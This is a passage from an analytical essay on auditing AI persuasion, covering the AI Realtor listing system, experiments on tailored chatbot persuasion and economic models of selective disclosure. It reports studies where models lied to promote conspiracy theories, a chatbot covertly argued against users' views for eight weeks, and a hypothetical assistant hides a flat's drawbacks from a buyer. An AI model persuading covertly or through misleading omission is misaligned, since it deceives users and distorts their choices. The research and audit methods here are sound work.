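If a home has good evidence for only six features, a quota of ten could let four weak ones fill the remaining places unless something removes them first. Wu and colleagues describe the selected features as both marketable and preferred, which suggests that weak ones have already been removed by then. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the system's two lead authors, also describes the design as putting factual grounding before style. But the printed formula applies to every feature, and the researchers don't specify what happens when fewer than ten reach 0.5. An auditor of a commercial system with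 this design could check whether weak features get through by choosing an unremarkable flat and asking for the ten features the system selected.

If the ratings barely affect the list, most of the personalisation probably happens afterwards, in the language model. Its prompt contains the ten features, every attribute of the home, the buyer's general preferences and ratings, and an instruction to emphasise whatever matches them. The model can mention attributes outside the ten or omit some of the ten, and it can vary how strongly it words each point.

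In one published example, AI Realtor described a three-bedroom Chicago flat as "perfectly situated for a single mother seeking convenience and safety". That phrase presumably came from the buyer's profile, since no attribute of a flat could have supplied it. The buyer preferred the version by plain GPT-4o, though the stated reason was that it got to the point faster.

### Adding locally rare features

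Another module looks for features that are unusual in the area, on the theory that surprise makes a description more enjoyable and memorable. It considers only features with an s of at least 0.5, so the evidence threshold clearly applies here. The module compares the home with others in its neighbourhood, its postcode and its city, and with the ten most similar listings. It keeps any feature whose score is in the top 30% of at least one of these groups.

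Comparing each feature with four groups gives it four chances to rank in the top 30%. If the groups were unrelated, the probability of doing so in at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The groups overlap, so the actual probability is lower, but it is still above 30%. For example, a brightness score of 0.62 might be ordinary for the city but high for the neighbourhood. The assistant could then truthfully tell Maya that such light is rare in the neighbourhood and leave out the city.

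The module also ranks scores that reflect realtors' habits. When AI Realtor placed one loft among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago, a participant commented, "What does that even mean. That is nonsense." The participant had a point, because the ranking most likely meant that the network had given at least 98% of the city's listings a lower amenities score, and that score reflects how realtors would write about the loft. The same technique worked better when the claim was specific. Another participant chose a description partly because it described ample storage as rare at that price.

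### What the participants preferred

Wu and colleagues recruited about 100 Illinois residents who knew Chicago's housing market and asked each to compare ten pairs of descriptions of homes from a pool of about 1,000 listings. For each home, participants saw photographs and basic facts. They then read two descriptions without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one that made them more interested. The human descriptions were the originals from Zillow, while AI Realtor wrote a new one for each participant based on the interview. The researchers used screening questions, nearly identical pairs and deliberately dull descriptions to check that people were paying attention.

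They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank themselves. Every writer starts at 1000, and each comparison moves up to 32 points from the loser to the winner, with more points for an unexpected win. A writer rated e1 should beat one rated e0 with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((e0 − e1)/400))

Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one point of score. The full system reached 1318, and the human realtors reached 947. Plain GPT-4o, which received all the attributes but no selected features, reached 1052.

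The 371-point Elo gap between AI Realtor and the human realtors implies that AI Realtor should win 89% of their direct comparisons. Its reported win rate was 70%, which corresponds to a gap of only 147 points. The figures can differ because the 70% comes only from those direct comparisons, while the 89% is predicted from ratings that depend on every comparison among eleven kinds of writer, including the deliberately dull one, which ended at 301. Elo assumes that a single scale of strength explains all the results. If the realtors lost heavily to other versions of the software, or AI Realtor beat those versions heavily, the rating gap between AI Realtor and the realtors would widen without any change in their direct results. The ratings are also noisy, because there were only about 1,000 comparisons and each could move a rating by up to 32 points.

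Wu and colleagues have not released the file behind the Elo chart because, they say, it derives from sensitive data, so outsiders can't work out how much each explanation contributes. The 70% figure is a better guide than the chart to how often people chose AI Realtor over a realtor.

### How much came from knowing the buyer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also tested versions of the system with some modules removed. The first version of their paper, *Grounded Persuasive Language Generation for Automated Marketing*, gives the ratings for two language models. Its chart puts the full system at 1315, while its text gives 1318.

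| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1052 | 1024 |
| With marketable features | 1151 | 1037 |
| With personalisation as well | 1230 | 1087 |
| With locally rare features as well | 1315 | 1034 |

The version that used only marketable features had no information about the buyer. With GPT-4o, it still scored 204 points above the realtors, more than half of the full system's lead. Personalisation added 79 points, which implies a win rate of about 61% over the same system without it. Rare features added about 85 more.

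With GPT-4o mini, personalisation raised the score by 50 points, but adding rare features then lowered it by 53, so the full system scored about the same as the plain model. The smaller model may have used the rankings poorly. Whatever the cause, a module that helps one model can hurt another.

Wu and colleagues caution that the individual steps may not be statistically significant. When they recomputed the ratings from three-quarters of the votes, some differed from the final figures by as much as 30 points. They are less careful when they call plain GPT-4o "on par" with the realtors, because it was 105 points ahead, a wider gap than either personalisation or rare features produced.

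The steps also don't isolate the effect of each module. The prompt for rare features includes an instruction to highlight whatever matches the buyer's preferences, so some of the last 85 points may come from personalisation. Because c was so small, the 79 points for personalisation probably come more from the preferences in the prompt than from the formula.

Smoother prose from GPT-4o can't account for AI Realtor's lead over the human realtors. To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o polish the realtors' descriptions without changing their content. In 336 new comparisons, AI Realtor won 254, lost 51 and tied 31, a win rate of 83% excluding ties. The polished descriptions even seem to have done worse against AI Realtor than the originals had. The polishing may have removed something people liked, or the new participants may have had different tastes.

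The polished descriptions still contained nothing about the buyer. Reviewers had suggested a stronger comparison, in which GPT-4o would rewrite the realtor's text using the buyer's preferences, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not replace it. A comparison with mismatched profiles, in which Maya also rated the description written for Daniel, would be useful too.

### What the experiment checked and measured

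The researchers checked whether AI Realtor made things up by having GPT-4o compare its descriptions and the realtors' with the listing data. Price, floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms had to match exactly, while a rough match earned partial credit for the address and the list of the home's highlights. AI Realtor scored higher than the realtors on the exact facts and about the same on the other two, and human checkers reached similar conclusions. The realtors lost marks mainly for vagueness, as in "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft".

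This is good evidence that AI Realtor copies numbers correctly, but it has little bearing on whether a flat it calls quiet really is. The score is the number of accurately described attributes divided by the number mentioned, so omissions don't lower it. A description that called the flat quiet and left out the night bus could still get full marks for the exact facts.

Yang defends the distinction because the checks apply to raw attributes, while the predicted features mainly determine which selling points to emphasise. Buyers are unlikely to make that distinction. Maya reads "quiet" as a claim about the flat, and it matters more to her than the exact floor area.

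The published descriptions contain many claims that these checks would not catch. AI Realtor called one condominium's $389 monthly fee "manageable" without knowing whether the buyer could afford it, and the description that mentioned a single mother also promised "top-tier safety". Participants didn't reliably penalise such claims. Plain GPT-4o credited a Chicago house with a "close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus", while the competing description placed the pool at a nearby park. The participant chose GPT-4o's description because it was longer.

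The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o mini could stand in for the participants. They gave it a person's profile and some of that person's earlier choices and comments, and had it predict the remaining choices. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better than guessing for 79% of people. More than half of its errors had no clear explanation. Among the rest, Wu and colleagues attribute 25% to preferences that the person had never stated or had contradicted, and 12% to the model's bias towards longer descriptions. An auditor can use simulated buyers to collect examples of the claims a system generates for different people, but not to estimate how persuasive the system is.

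The experiment's findings all rest on which description people preferred for a home they might consider. The first version of the paper overstates the result by calling it "superhuman persuasion". Nobody booked a viewing or made an offer, and the researchers did not report whether participants came away with accurate beliefs about the homes or would later have regretted choosing one. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues that did measure an action. It found that marketing emails by a fine-tuned language model got 33% more clicks than those by human experts.

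The participants were also better protected than many real buyers because they could see the photographs and basic facts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a flat may see only what the chatbot chooses to mention. To test what buyers believe, the property website could ask them to estimate how noisy the bedroom is at night, once after reading the description and again after a viewing. If the buyers who most wanted quiet were also the most disappointed, the descriptions would be a likely cause.

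### When the selection happens inside the model

Most chatbots have no formula like AI Realtor's. The property website could give a language model Maya's profile and all the facts about the flat, and ask it to describe the flat to her. This is cheaper than training a network on 50,000 listings and needs no interview. The model still selects some facts and drops others, but it does this within the same enormous calculation that produces the words, and it doesn't record a score or a list of rejected claims.

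Maya might well get a better description from a capable model, which can infer that someone who wants quiet would need to know about a night bus. A formula built from sellers' vocabulary can only pick out selling points, but other people can inspect it. An auditor with the scores and settings can change Maya's rating for quiet from 5 to 1 and calculate exactly which claims appear or disappear. With the same data, the auditor could also count the claims, across every flat and buyer, that passed only because of a rating.

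With the chatbot, an auditor has to infer the selection from the answers. This means keeping the facts fixed, changing the profile and repeating the request enough times to separate the profile's effect from the model's ordinary variation. Asking the model why it left out the bus can't replace this test. Balepur and colleagues found that, for choices between answers, language models can produce a convincing reason for either option.

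AI Realtor combines the two kinds of selection, and many commercial systems that advertise an explicit rule might too. In such a system, comparing the full set of facts, the features the rule selected and the final text for the same request helps show where a claim was dropped or added. If the night bus is in the facts but not among the selected features, the rule or the list of features it can choose from excluded it. If the rule selected the bus but the text doesn't mention it, the language model left it out. If the text calls the flat quiet when "quiet" was not among the selected features, the model added the claim, and changing c won't remove it.

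## Measure how much tailoring adds to persuasion

The assistant changes its claims from one buyer to the next, but that alone doesn't show that the changes persuade anyone. The audit also needs to measure how much more persuasive a tailored description is than a generic one. In the largest experiment so far, that difference was small.

### A fair generic message

For a fair comparison, the same model should write both messages from the same facts, at the same length and with the same instruction to persuade. The only difference should be that the model doesn't see the profile when it writes the generic version. If the website instead tests Maya's description against an estate agent's old brochure, the result combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of better writing.

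Tailored messages also have to be compared with the best generic message, because a website without profiles would presumably test several descriptions and use the one that worked best. Ben Tappin and colleagues applied this standard in their experiment with campaign videos.

A chatbot with no profile of the user can still respond to what the user says, so experiments with chatbots usually measure how much it helps to know something about the person in advance. A profile may add very little in these experiments even if responding to the individual matters a great deal.

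### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose researchers measure opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the answers have a standard deviation of 25, which means that people typically differ from the average by about that much. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between the tailored and generic messages. They call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The number of people they need in each group is

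n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% rule and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a difference of half a point, n is 39,200.

Researchers need fewer people if they also ask for each person's opinion before the message, because they can then account for much of the variation between individuals. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the researchers need 1 − r² times as many people as they would without the earlier question. With a correlation of 0.8, they need 36% as many.

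| True difference | People per group, no earlier measure | People per group, earlier measure with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 14,100 |

Most studies of tailoring are far smaller than the bottom row requires, and their significant results can mislead. In a study with 100 people per group and no earlier measure, a gap has to reach about 7 points to count as significant. If tailoring actually adds half a point, the study will produce a significant result about 5% of the time, barely more often than if tailoring did nothing. Each of those results will exaggerate the effect by a factor of about 14 or more, and roughly a third will point the wrong way, with the generic message ahead. A collection of small studies could therefore contain a few large effects in both directions even if the true effect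 were always half a point.

The property website's invented trial has the same problem. To detect a rise in bookings from 30% to 32%, it would need about 8,400 buyers per group instead of 1,000. Few academics can recruit that many people, but a large website might do it in a week. The operator may already have run such a comparison, so an auditor should ask for the results.

### Experiments that found an advantage

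Evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive predates chatbots. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailored versions did better at changing behaviour.

Sandra Matz and colleagues brought language models into this research in 2024 by having ChatGPT write consumer marketing, political appeals and health campaign messages, with the language or content matched to each reader's psychological profile. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated the matched messages significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and that the matched messages made them significantly more willing to pay or donate. The ratings are weaker evidence than the willingness to pay.

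The best-known result from conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. They debated propositions such as that students should wear school uniforms, and the researchers assigned each participant a side at random. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

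GPT-4 with the six facts had 81% higher odds of drawing people towards its side than human debaters without them. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. This gap combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, though news reports could easily credit it all to personalisation. GPT-4 without the facts had 22% higher odds than the humans, a gap that chance could explain. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second suggests that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. If the facts made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

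This direct comparison of tailored with generic persuasion favours tailoring, but it rests on only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, and samples that small tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The generic version was also a weak opponent. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and people who debated it when it had no facts about them became, on average, more attached to the side they had been told to argue. Giving human debaters the same six facts did not make them detectably more persuasive. On topics where people held strong opinions, even tailored GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans.

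### Experiments that found little or none

Hackenburg and Margetts found in 2024 that political messages tailored to the reader's real attributes were no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran a similar comparison twice in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on what schools should teach. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

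Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. Neither the tailored message nor the conversation did better than the generic message, and the interviews often had the weakest effect. The researchers also summarised each message's central argument in a sentence and mapped the summaries by similarity. Tailored and generic messages differed in presentation, but their arguments largely overlapped. GPT-4 may have been able to produce only one good case about immigration, which it then gave to everyone.

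Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller effect. A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found one. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

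The researchers gave the models information about people in three ways. They put a participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it into the prompt. They trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine other facts, such as age and party. They also trained a separate model to pick, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

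So tailoring did make the models more persuasive, but other changes had much larger effects. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which likewise ranks training and prompting above personalisation for making models more persuasive. Those methods also made the models less accurate. An auditor who examines only the profile could miss a system prompt with five times the effect of tailoring.

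Some findings in favour of tailoring disappear once researchers add a comparison without it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an example from Lin and colleagues. In their first three experiments on political persuasion, every chatbot tailored its answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a chatbot that didn't tailor, and the researchers found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers.

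Research on advertising has a similar gap. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, 400 people chose between advertisements matched to their personality, some created by a language model and some by human experts, and picked the model's 51.1% of the time. Another 800 people saw advertisements built on general principles such as authority and scarcity, and picked the model's 59.1% of the time. These results don't show that general appeals work better than personal ones, because both tests compared the model's advertisements with ones created by people, and neither compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one.

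Tailoring can also shift the chatbot's own position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people read a fixed statement on a controversial topic, debated a chatbot, or debated a chatbot that knew their background. People's opinions hardly moved, but the chatbots shifted considerably towards the views of the people they were debating, and personalisation increased both shifts. A model that knows a lot about Maya may use that knowledge to agree with her, which would make it less persuasive without necessarily improving its advice.

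### Advice and decisions

Most of this research concerns political opinions, which people may have held for years, whereas Maya has to decide whether to spend a Saturday on a flat she has never seen. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to her situation, but their results seem to contradict each other.

Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The chatbot used the same arguments with everyone. With half the participants, it said it would explain the arguments in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and it added analogies to match. Some participants also got a warm version with praise and emojis.

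The plain, neutral chatbot reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the chatbot about 7 points less persuasive on a scale of 0 to 100, although the data are consistent with anything from 0.5 to 13.5 points. Warmth alone reduced persuasiveness by about as much. The chatbot that was both tailored and warm was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. In every group, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, and neither tailoring nor warmth had a detectable effect on these decisions.

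Rahman and colleagues had 240 people with investment experience rank three pharmaceutical companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and there was a reasonable case for any order. The chatbot argued for an order the researchers had assigned it in advance. With half the participants, it connected its arguments to their income, household, occupation and values. Separately, it matched its writing style to the personalities of half the participants.

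Of the people who heard arguments connected to their lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Their rankings also moved further towards the chatbot's. Matching the writing style had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Participants who received tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but they rated the chatbot no more correct or trustworthy than the other participants did, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the effect.

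It is hard to see why tailoring would change so many rankings but barely affect participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings shifted towards the chatbot's favourite by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without. Many people may have thought two of the companies were almost equally good, so that a slight push was enough to swap them. The mismatch could also be due to luck, since the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, which would be 9 points on the scale used in the sample-size table.

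Neither experiment lasted longer than one conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, the second group's had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about them. On most measures, including closeness to the chatbot and willingness to accept impossible suggestions from it, personalisation made no detectable difference. After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people without personalisation, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, though the gap narrowed over the week.

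The chatbot with a memory had stored nothing about the user on the first day, so knowledge about the user can't have caused that early reluctance. The instructions to personalise may have caused it by making the chatbot sound presumptuous. Switching on personalisation changes both the system prompt and the data, so a fair test has to measure their effects separately.

Five days is also a short time for a product that someone may use for years. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier longitudinal trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past chats had no effect on users' social or emotional health but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, which might matter for persuasion later on. None of these experiments followed tailored persuasion for months.

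### Why the results differ

The depth of the profile doesn't explain the disagreement well. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that tailoring to someone's age or party shouldn't help if the person cares little about that trait, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. This fits the weak results for demographics, but GPT-4 used demographics successfully against Salvi's debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also included people's own written reasons in their prompts, which are about as personal as a profile gets, and tailoring still added less than a point.

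Whether the information bears on the decision probably matters more. A gardener learns nothing about flood risk from an analogy with gardening, and it made the answers in Yazan's experiment about 21 words longer, which Yazan and colleagues suggest diluted the arguments. An investor's income, by contrast, affects how much risk they can afford, so mentioning it gives them a reason to reconsider. Maya's wish for quiet is even more relevant to choosing a flat. If this explanation is right, political experiments will underestimate how much a profile adds to a shopping assistant's persuasiveness.

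The measured gain from tailoring also depends on how persuasive the generic message is. Salvi's untailored GPT-4, limited to a sentence or two, persuaded almost nobody, so tailoring had plenty of room to improve on it. The generic conversations in Hackenburg's study already moved people by 8.5 points. A company that reports a large gain from tailoring may have started with poor generic messages, and writing better ones might have helped just as much.

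Conversation narrows the gap between tailored and generic chatbots because the generic one picks up information about the person as they talk. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and that talking to it had an effect 2.94 points larger. Some of the difference may have come from answering people's objections. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more information than a 200-word message, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, perhaps because their conversations were short.

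Finally, a small change of opinion can have a larger effect on a choice when the options are close. In the Bradley–Terry model, an extra 0.2 points for one of two equally attractive flats raises the chance that Maya chooses it from 50% to 55%. If that flat already leads by four points, the same increase raises its chance only from 98.2% to 98.5%. An average across everyone hides this difference. It would also be the same whether tailoring moved every person by 0.43 points or moved one person in 23 by 10 points and nobody else.

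None of these experiments tested a system that uses a profile to decide which drawback to hide. Yazan and Rahman kept the arguments or evidence the same for everyone and varied only the framing. The political studies let the model choose its arguments, but didn't measure what it left out for each person. The experiments therefore don't show an auditor of the home-search assistant how many more people would book a viewing if the assistant mentioned the night bus only to heavy sleepers.

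### Answering a person's own reasons

Conversations about conspiracy theories rely on a different kind of tailoring. The model has to find out why a person believes the theory, which their age and party do little to reveal, and then answer that reason with evidence. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seems to wave needs a different answer from someone who thinks the radiation would have killed the crew.

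Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with the effect lasting two months. This is remarkable because these beliefs are thought to be very hard to change. It is less clear how much of the effect came from tailoring because, as Yazan and colleagues point out, all the persuasive conversations were personalised. The experiment had no group in which the model argued equally well without knowing the person's reasons.

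A later paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), summarises research suggesting that language models persuade mainly because they can supply a great deal of relevant evidence clearly. Tailoring may still help make the evidence relevant, since evidence about radiation would do little to persuade someone who doubts the moon landing because of the flag. A direct test of tailoring could give one model the person's reasons and another only the name of the theory, and require both to present the same number of facts.

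In four experiments reported in the same paper, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models were allowed to lie. They could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing for the truth. People whose chatbot had promoted the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI.

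Arguments against a conspiracy theory did have some advantages. They more often changed people's minds by a very large amount, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for the theory. People who had heard a theory debunked wrote much more accurate mock social media posts, while hearing it promoted had little effect on what they wrote. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

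An accuracy rule would restrain the home-search assistant less than it would a model arguing for conspiracy theories. Most conspiracy theories are false, so a model that has to stick to the truth soon runs out of arguments for them. But the flat does face south, and the assistant can answer all of Maya's worries truthfully without raising the one she hasn't thought of.

### What survives outside the laboratory

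Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Most laboratory studies measure only acceptance, because they ensure that everyone receives the message. Their participants have agreed to take part and are usually paid for their attention.

In the American midterms, at most about one in 50 people who received campaign texts exchanged ten or more texts with a bot, according to one vendor's figures. If each of those conversations moved the person by 8.5 points, as in Hackenburg's study, and the texts had no effect on anyone else, the average shift across all recipients would be at most about 0.17 points. Giving the bot a profile of each person would add less than 0.01 points to that average.

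*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

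Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone could probably explain this effect. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same question. The participants were therefore not unusually stubborn. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, the open conversation would have moved them 9 points, much as in the laboratory studies.

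Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This seems right for politics, since people mostly ask chatbots about other things, and a chatbot that has to wait for someone to mention economic policy may rarely get the chance to argue about it. But the experiment varied whether the chatbot argued covertly, not how much it knew about the user, so it can't show what a detailed profile would have added.

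Other writers have looked for real-world effects and found none. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should see the results by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks this is probably right, and that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning persuasive ability into influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

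The missing evidence counts strongly against large effects but only weakly against small ones. If chatbots had moved a national vote by 10 points, somebody would have noticed. Without random assignment, nobody could tell whether a half-point shift came from chatbots or from something else in the campaign. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reported cases of people using AI to influence others: extremist recruitment, multilingual propaganda and false identities that helped state-linked workers get hired. But it points out that such examples don't show how effective the influence was.

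Experiments on elections and donations have produced larger effects when people were in a conversation. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports on studies in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information it could produce, because coached experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. This again suggests that a persuader needs plenty of good material more than a detailed profile.

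Unlike a political chatbot, the shopping assistant doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up or draw Maya into a conversation, because she opens the website to talk about flats. But she can also look at the photographs, visit the flat and ask the neighbours about the bus, which few people can do with an economic policy. The laboratory results might therefore overstate the assistant's effect on which flat she buys and be about right for which flats she goes to see.

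Even a small effect could be worthwhile for the operator. If tailoring raised the booking rate among a million buyers by half a percentage point, it would produce 5,000 more viewings at almost no cost. The operator can test whether it does by giving a random group of buyers its best generic description instead of one tailored to their profile. If it follows both groups until they buy or give up, it can also compare how many made an offer, how many withdrew after a viewing, and how many complained about something the description left out.

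## Decide when tailoring has become manipulation

Measuring the effect of tailoring doesn't settle whether the assistant treated Maya fairly, since an honest description may persuade more people than a manipulative one. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed various tests, and most of them come down to four questions. Does the selection of facts leave the user with false beliefs? Is its aim hidden? Does it exploit a weakness or bypass reasoning? Whose interests does it serve? The answers often support different verdicts on the same message. The law has its own definitions, which an operator must check separately.

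### Does the selection leave the user with false beliefs?

Selective disclosure can mislead without any false statements. Suppose Maya cares only about light and quiet, and flats are equally likely to be light and quiet, light and noisy, dark and quiet, or dark and noisy. The assistant knows both facts about a flat but has room for only one, so it mentions a good one if it can, choosing at random when both are good. It can say something good about three of the four kinds, and only one of those three is good in both respects. So when Maya reads that a flat is light, the probability that it is also quiet is 1/3. If she assumes that the assistant picked its fact at random, she will wrongly put the probability at 1/2, even though everything she read was true.

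The buyer's error grows when the assistant has more selling points to choose from. Suppose ten features matter to her, each good in half of all flats, and the assistant names five good ones whenever it can. When it does, a trusting buyer assumes that about half of the other five are good, but on average only 20% are.

An auditor can look for this harm by comparing what buyers believe with the facts, without knowing anyone's motives. But Maya was wrong partly because she trusted the seller. A wary buyer, who expects every seller to pick the best fact, would correctly assume 1/3.

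*Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2020) analyses when this kind of targeting helps buyers and when it harms them. In its model, a product has two features and the seller can reveal only one. A seller with data about the buyer reveals whichever feature the buyer will like more. For example, a ski resort might show family activities to parents and snowboarding to younger people. A seller without data in effect picks a feature at random.

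Suppose each of a flat's two features is worth between 0 and 1 to Maya, with all values equally likely, and her present home is worth 1. If she learns about a random feature and moves only when the flat seems better, she ends up with a home worth 1.125 on average. If she learns about the better feature and knows it is the better one, the average rises to 1.148. If she learns about the better feature but thinks it was chosen at random, the average is 1.125 again. For example, when she reads about a feature worth 0.6, she values the flat at 1.1 and moves. This is a mistake, because such flats are worth only 0.9 on average. But she also moves to some good flats that she would have rejected after reading about a random feature, and in this example the gains and losses cancel exactly.

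Hoffmann and colleagues prove that wary buyers benefit from targeting under a wide range of assumptions about how values vary. If values cluster symmetrically around the average, trusting buyers benefit too, as long as their alternative is at least as good as the average product on offer. Neither result holds in every case. In the example with light and quiet, a wary buyer whose present home is worth 1.4 good qualities would average 1.45 with a random fact and 1.40 with a selected one.

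Competition protects trusting buyers. Suppose two similar sellers each reveal the better feature of their flat, worth 0.8 in the first flat and 0.6 in the second. A trusting buyer values the flats at 1.3 and 1.1, while a wary buyer values them at 1.2 and 0.9. The trusting buyer overrates both flats, but both buyers choose the first.

Personal prices make this less reassuring. If sellers can set a different price for each buyer, the one who wins a buyer can charge the difference between her valuations of the two products, which is 0.2 for the trusting buyer and 0.3 for the wary one. With only two sellers, targeting then leaves wary buyers worse off, because it makes the products seem more different and so raises prices, but wary buyers gain when there are enough sellers. A single seller can charge a trusting buyer the full amount she wrongly thinks the flat is worth, leaving her worse off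 than if she hadn't bought it.

The home-search assistant doesn't fit the reassuring cases very well. If it describes every flat on the website in the same way, the exaggeration cancels out when Maya compares those flats with each other, but not when she compares one of them with staying in her present home, because she knows all its faults. Buyers in the model also know which feature the seller hasn't mentioned, whereas Maya can hardly allow for a night bus that she has no reason to suspect.

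### Steering without false beliefs

A seller can even steer a buyer whose beliefs are accurate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, correctly concludes that each of those 60 is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts them all.

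The judge's beliefs are also correct on average. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% for 60 defendants and at zero for the other 40, which averages to the true rate of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility, and show that it is the only limit a rational listener places on the persuader. Yet the judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would have been right about 70 of the 100 defendants if she had acquitted everyone without one, and she is still right about 70, with 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions.

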